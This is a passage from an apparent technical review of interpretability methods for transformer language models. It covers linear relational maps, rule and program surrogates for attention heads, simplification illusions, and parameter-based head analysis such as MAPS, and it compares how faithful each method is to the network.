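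High fidelity can also be trivial. If a model gives the same probabilities for every sentence, a surrogate can match them perfectly while ignoring its input. Valer and colleagues therefore also measure how much the model's answers vary.

### A linear map from subject to object

The best-known work on fidelity, *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023), derives a simple approximation from the network's own calculations instead of training one. Suppose GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, receives "Miles Davis plays the" and predicts "trumpet". Let *s* be the hidden state of the last token of "Miles Davis" at a middle layer, and let *o* be the final hidden state, from which the model predicts the next word. GPT-J's computation between the two is a complicated function *F* that turns *s* into *o*.

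Like a curve seen from close up, *F* looks straight near any one point. Its slope is the Jacobian, a table of how much each number in *o* changes when each number in *s* changes slightly. If *s* and *o* were each one number instead of thousands, *F*(*s*) might be *s*<sup>2</sup>. At *s* = 3 the slope is 6, so the straight-line approximation is 9 + 6(*s* − 3). At 3.1 this gives 9.6, close to the true 9.61, but at 5 it gives 21 instead of 25. A line based on Miles Davis will therefore work for other musicians only if *F* is nearly straight across all of them.

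Hernandez and colleagues averaged the approximations for eight subjects. If *J<sub>i</sub>* is the Jacobian at subject *i*, the result is

$$\hat{o} = \beta W s + b, \qquad W = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} J_i, \qquad b = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\left(F(s_i) - J_i s_i\right)$$

The factor β, which was 2.25 for GPT-J, corrects for slopes that came out too shallow. The formula is simple, but *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or nearly 17 million numbers.

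Hernandez and colleagues measured fidelity, which they call faithfulness, as how often the map and GPT-J predicted the same first token of the object. They tested 47 relations, including facts, common sense and word forms. The score was over 60% for almost half of them. For the chief executives of companies, it stayed below 6%, even though GPT-J named 69 of the executives correctly. The map tended to fail when the answers were names of people or companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the model may have too many possible names to encode linearly at a single layer.

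They tested only the 5,474 of 11,089 examples that GPT-J answered correctly. On these, agreeing with GPT-J is the same as being right, so the scores don't show whether the map would reproduce GPT-J's mistakes.

Sometimes the map disagrees with the output because the hidden state still contains information that something else in the prompt has overridden. In one test, 11,891 prompts each stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then began the sentence again. GPT-J almost always repeated the false answer, and its top prediction was the true answer only 2% of the time. The map, applied to the hidden state of the last mention of the subject, gave the true answer 54% of the time.

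### Using the map to change an answer

If the map describes something GPT-J uses, running it backwards should show how to change the answer. To make GPT-J predict "guitar" for Miles Davis, Hernandez and colleagues took the final hidden state *o*′ that it produced for the guitarist Cat Stevens and calculated

$$\Delta s = W^{-1}(o' - o)$$

With single numbers, if *W* is 2 and *o* has to rise from 4 to 10, *s* has to rise by 3. They added Δ*s* to the hidden state of "Miles Davis", let the remaining layers run, and counted a success if "guitar" became the top prediction. (In practice they used an approximate inverse that keeps only the strongest directions in *W*.)

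For the relations they plotted in detail, this edit worked about as well as replacing the whole hidden state for Miles Davis with the one for Cat Stevens. Across relations, editing success had a correlation of 0.84 with faithfulness when they chose the layer and other settings to make the edits work best. The correlation was weaker when they chose the settings to maximize faithfulness.

This is much better evidence of use than changing a surrogate's own output, because GPT-J's later layers determine the result. But it doesn't show that those layers compute a linear map. For almost every relation, the edits succeeded more often than the map's predictions did, as we would expect if the function were curved but its slope still pointed in a useful direction.

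### Why some relations fit and others don't

Later studies have tried to explain why linear maps work much better for some relations than for others. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) reports that they work best for relations whose subjects and objects often appear together in the pretraining text, and that this holds throughout pretraining. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) reports that, for word forms, the matrix alone, without the constant *b*, did nearly as well as the full map in GPT-J and Llama-7b.

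In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) found the same unevenness in OLMo-3-7B, a recent open model. The map's predictions matched the model's for 87.5% of capital cities (for only 24 countries) and 7.5% of people's fathers. Unlike Hernandez and colleagues, they included the facts the model got wrong.

They then asked whether the difference lies in the relation or in how the model represents the subject. They computed Jacobians for a neutral prompt, "{} is known for", to see which words each subject's hidden state promoted. If those words included the model's answer for a relation, the linear map for that relation tended to be faithful, even though the prompt never mentioned the relation. The rank correlation was 0.74 over 28 relations, and between 0.43 and 0.69 in six other models. On this view, capitals fit a linear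 map because a country's hidden state already promotes the name of its capital, whereas a person's hidden state rarely promotes the name of their father.

Another of their experiments tested what each term of the map contributes, using 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. The model gave the correct capital for all 22, but the capital map did so for only 12. Combining the constant *b* from the capital map with the other term, β*Ws*, from the map for largest cities still gave 12 correct capitals. The constant alone gave none. The constant apparently determines which relation the map answers, while the matrix supplies information about the country that is useful for either relation. This fits Christ and colleagues' earlier finding that a map made for one relation often works for another.

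Rohweder and colleagues also show that a faithfulness score can be misleading. When the model had to name a person's university, its next token was "University" for 54 of 91 people. A map that always predicted "University" would agree with the model 59% of the time without distinguishing one university from another. Researchers should therefore compare a map's faithfulness with the score it would get by always predicting the model's most common answer.

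Faithfulness scores also depend on which answers the surrogate is compared with. Christ and colleagues use "faithfulness" to mean agreement with the true answers, which is ordinary accuracy. They trained linear maps for 79 relations jointly and reached an accuracy of 0.42 on facts held back from training, where always guessing the most common answer would give 0.30.

A good linear fit does not mean that the model has stored the individual facts. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four models about invented things, such as which country "Tedoso Hall" is in. The better a linear map fitted a relation for real subjects, the more often the models made up an answer instead of declining, with correlations from 0.58 to 0.84 over 15 relations. Lu and colleagues suggest that a shared linear pattern makes it easy to produce a plausible answer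 for any subject, but they didn't test whether the maps predicted the invented answers.

### Rules and short programs

A matrix with millions of numbers is hard to read, so other researchers have tried to imitate parts of a network with written rules. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) did this for the attention heads of the smallest GPT-2. They used sparse autoencoders to split each head's output into features, then looked for rules that predict when a feature is active.

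Most of the rules are skip-grams, which match two items with any text between them. For example, a Canadian city followed later by "speaks" might activate a feature that promotes "English". An absence rule would suppress that feature if the city were Montreal. Counting rules depend on how often something appears. For example, one feature in the first layer tended to become more active as the word "games" occurred more often.

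Absence rules arise because tokens compete for attention. Suppose "speaks" gives "Toronto" an attention weight of 0.8, and "Toronto" pushes the "English" feature up with a strength of 1. The feature's activation is then 0.8. If "Montreal" is also in the text, it might get a weight of 0.6, reducing the weight on "Toronto" to 0.3, and push the feature down with a strength of 1. The total is 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3, and since activations can't be negative, the feature is off. Someone who read only examples that activated the feature would probably never notice the rule about Montreal.

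Friedman and colleagues calculated these strengths from the head's parameters and ranked 10,000 possible pairs for each feature. About 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most features well, but the fit was worse in higher layers. The test was fairly easy, because the rules only had to separate the 100 texts that activated a feature most strongly from 100 that didn't activate it at all. The rules refer directly to words only in the first layer. In higher layers, they refer to other features, which need descriptions of their own.

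Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, replaced rules with short Python programs. They showed a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, a summary of where an attention head attends in simple children's stories and had it write a program that predicts the head's attention weights from the text alone. They produced 1,664 programs, one for each head in four models, for about $150. They scored each program by the overlap between its weights *â* and the real weights *a*:

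$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \min(a_{ij}, \hat{a}_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j} \max(a_{ij}, \hat{a}_{ij})}$$

If a token's real attention weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the program predicts 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the smaller values in each pair add up to 0.7 and the larger ones to 1.3, so the overlap is 0.7 divided by 1.3, or 0.54. With the best available program for each head, the average overlap was 0.69 for GPT-2, though an appendix gives 0.61, and 0.79 for Llama 3.2 3B. BERT, which much of the work on attention has studied, had the worst fit. Hayes and colleagues suspect that attention in both directions is harder to capture in a program.

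The researchers also substituted the programs for the models' real attention weights. Replacing a quarter of the heads, starting with the best-fitting ones, raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token) by as little as 16% on average. Performance on multiple-choice questions held up with programs in 30% to 40% of the heads.

These results make the programs look more informative than they are. Many of the heads that the programs fit best are attention sinks, which attend mostly to the first token. On the multiple-choice questions, deleting the same heads did about as little harm as replacing them with programs, up to roughly half of the heads in GPT-2 and a third in TinyLlama. But replacing heads always gave GPT-2 lower perplexity than deleting them, so the programs did preserve something useful.

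In GPT-2, the program that best fitted a head had been written for a different head in 95.8% of cases. The programs therefore seem to describe common types of attention more than the peculiarities of individual heads. They predict only where a head attends, not what information it passes on.

### Faithful on familiar data, wrong on new data

A surrogate may have excellent fidelity only on the kind of data that the researcher tested. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) showed this with small transformers trained on nested brackets, an artificial language like the one Wen and colleagues used. The training strings had 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep.

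Compressing the queries and keys in the second layer's attention to four dimensions produced a simplified model that made almost exactly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the original was still nearly perfect but the simplified model often disagreed with it, so anyone who had studied the simplified model would have underestimated what the network had learned.

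Studying a simplified model can also lead researchers to overestimate the original network. When each token was made to attend only to its highest-scoring match, the simplified model was faithful to the original on new arrangements of brackets. On brackets nested more deeply than in training, the original was right about 75% of the time, and the simplified model did slightly better.

They suggest that compression keeps the coarse features, such as whether a bracket is at an odd or even depth, and loses finer ones. The coarse features are enough for familiar cases, where they usually give the same answer as the finer ones.

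The problem also appeared in models trained to complete Java code. One attention head helped copy names that had appeared earlier in the code. After the researchers simplified that head, the model agreed with the original on 75% of repeated words in Java, but on as few as 61% in other programming languages. The models were small, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time. Larger simplifications of larger models are probably no safer, but the researchers didn't test that.

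The same thing could easily happen with hypernyms. If every general word in the test set is similar to its partner, a surrogate that checks only generality can have 100% fidelity to a network that also checks similarity, and then disagree with it on raven/vehicle. Fidelity therefore has to be tested on new words and sentence patterns, just as accuracy does. Testing fidelity requires no new human labels, because the network supplies the answers.

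### Reading heads without a surrogate

It is also possible to look for semantic relations without fitting any small model. MAPS, the method introduced in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, calculates what a head would write if it attended to a given word. For each head it computes

$$M = E\, W_{VO}\, U$$

*E* contains the embedding of every token in the vocabulary, *W<sub>VO</sub>* combines the head's value and output matrices, and *U* converts vectors into scores for output tokens. In the product of these three matrices, the entry in the row for "France" and the column for "Paris" shows how strongly the head promotes "Paris" when the input is "France". A head's score for a relation is the share of known pairs in which the correct word is among the top few in the first word's row, usually the top 10 or 25. A head counts as implementing the relation if its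 score is at least 15%.

The calculation needs no input sentences, but it ignores how earlier layers change a word's vector before it reaches the head. The researchers therefore compared the scores with the heads' outputs on real prompts. In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation was 0.85 for capitals and 0.73 for the object-category relation, which is close to hypernymy.

Removing the heads that MAPS had identified reduced one model's accuracy on capitals from 97% to zero, while removing the same number of random heads left it at 95%. Accuracy on categories fell from 78% to 39%, compared with a fall to 68% for random heads, and accuracy on control tasks fell only from 90% to 87%. The identified heads matter for categories, but the model can still answer many of those questions without them. MAPS works only for words that are single tokens, which rules out many of the rarer words needed for a hypernym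 study.

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning*, scored heads on running text instead. They used summaries of scientific papers in which annotators had marked seven relations, including "hyponym of" and "used for". For each marked pair, they looked for heads that attended mainly to one of the two entities, and then measured how much those heads promoted the other:

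$$a = \frac{q_{\text{partner}}}{\sum_k q_k}$$

Here *q<sub>k</sub>* is how far the head raises the probability of an earlier token *k* above the average for all earlier tokens, with negative values set to zero. If *q<sub>k</sub>* is 0.03 for the partner and 0.01 and 0.02 for two other words, the score is 0.5. In InternLM2-1.8B, between 5 and 15 of the 384 heads stood out for each relation.

Ren and colleagues replaced every entity with a single capital letter, because many entities consisted of several tokens. The letters "B" and "D" don't show that one entity is a kind of the other, so the scores reflect relations expressed in the text, not word meanings that the model learned in pretraining. Related entities also tend to be close together in the text, so a head that promotes words near the one it attends to might score well on several relations.

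### Which method to use

MAPS is a good place to start for hypernyms in a model whose parameters are available, because it takes little compute and identifies specific candidate heads to remove. Ren and colleagues' method is more suitable when the relation exists only in the text, as in a story that introduces an invented animal. Neither method helps much if the knowledge is in the feed-forward layers.

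A surrogate fitted to the network's outputs is better than one fitted to human labels for predicting how the network will answer, including its mistakes. The linear map also suggests how to change an answer, but it requires relations whose objects have distinctive first tokens. Rules and programs are worth trying for finding out what makes a particular attention head active or where it attends.

Human labels are still the better target for finding out whether correct information is present at all, as in the case of England and Oslo. They are also better for a monitor that has to catch false answers, because a surrogate that copies the network's mistakes can't flag them.
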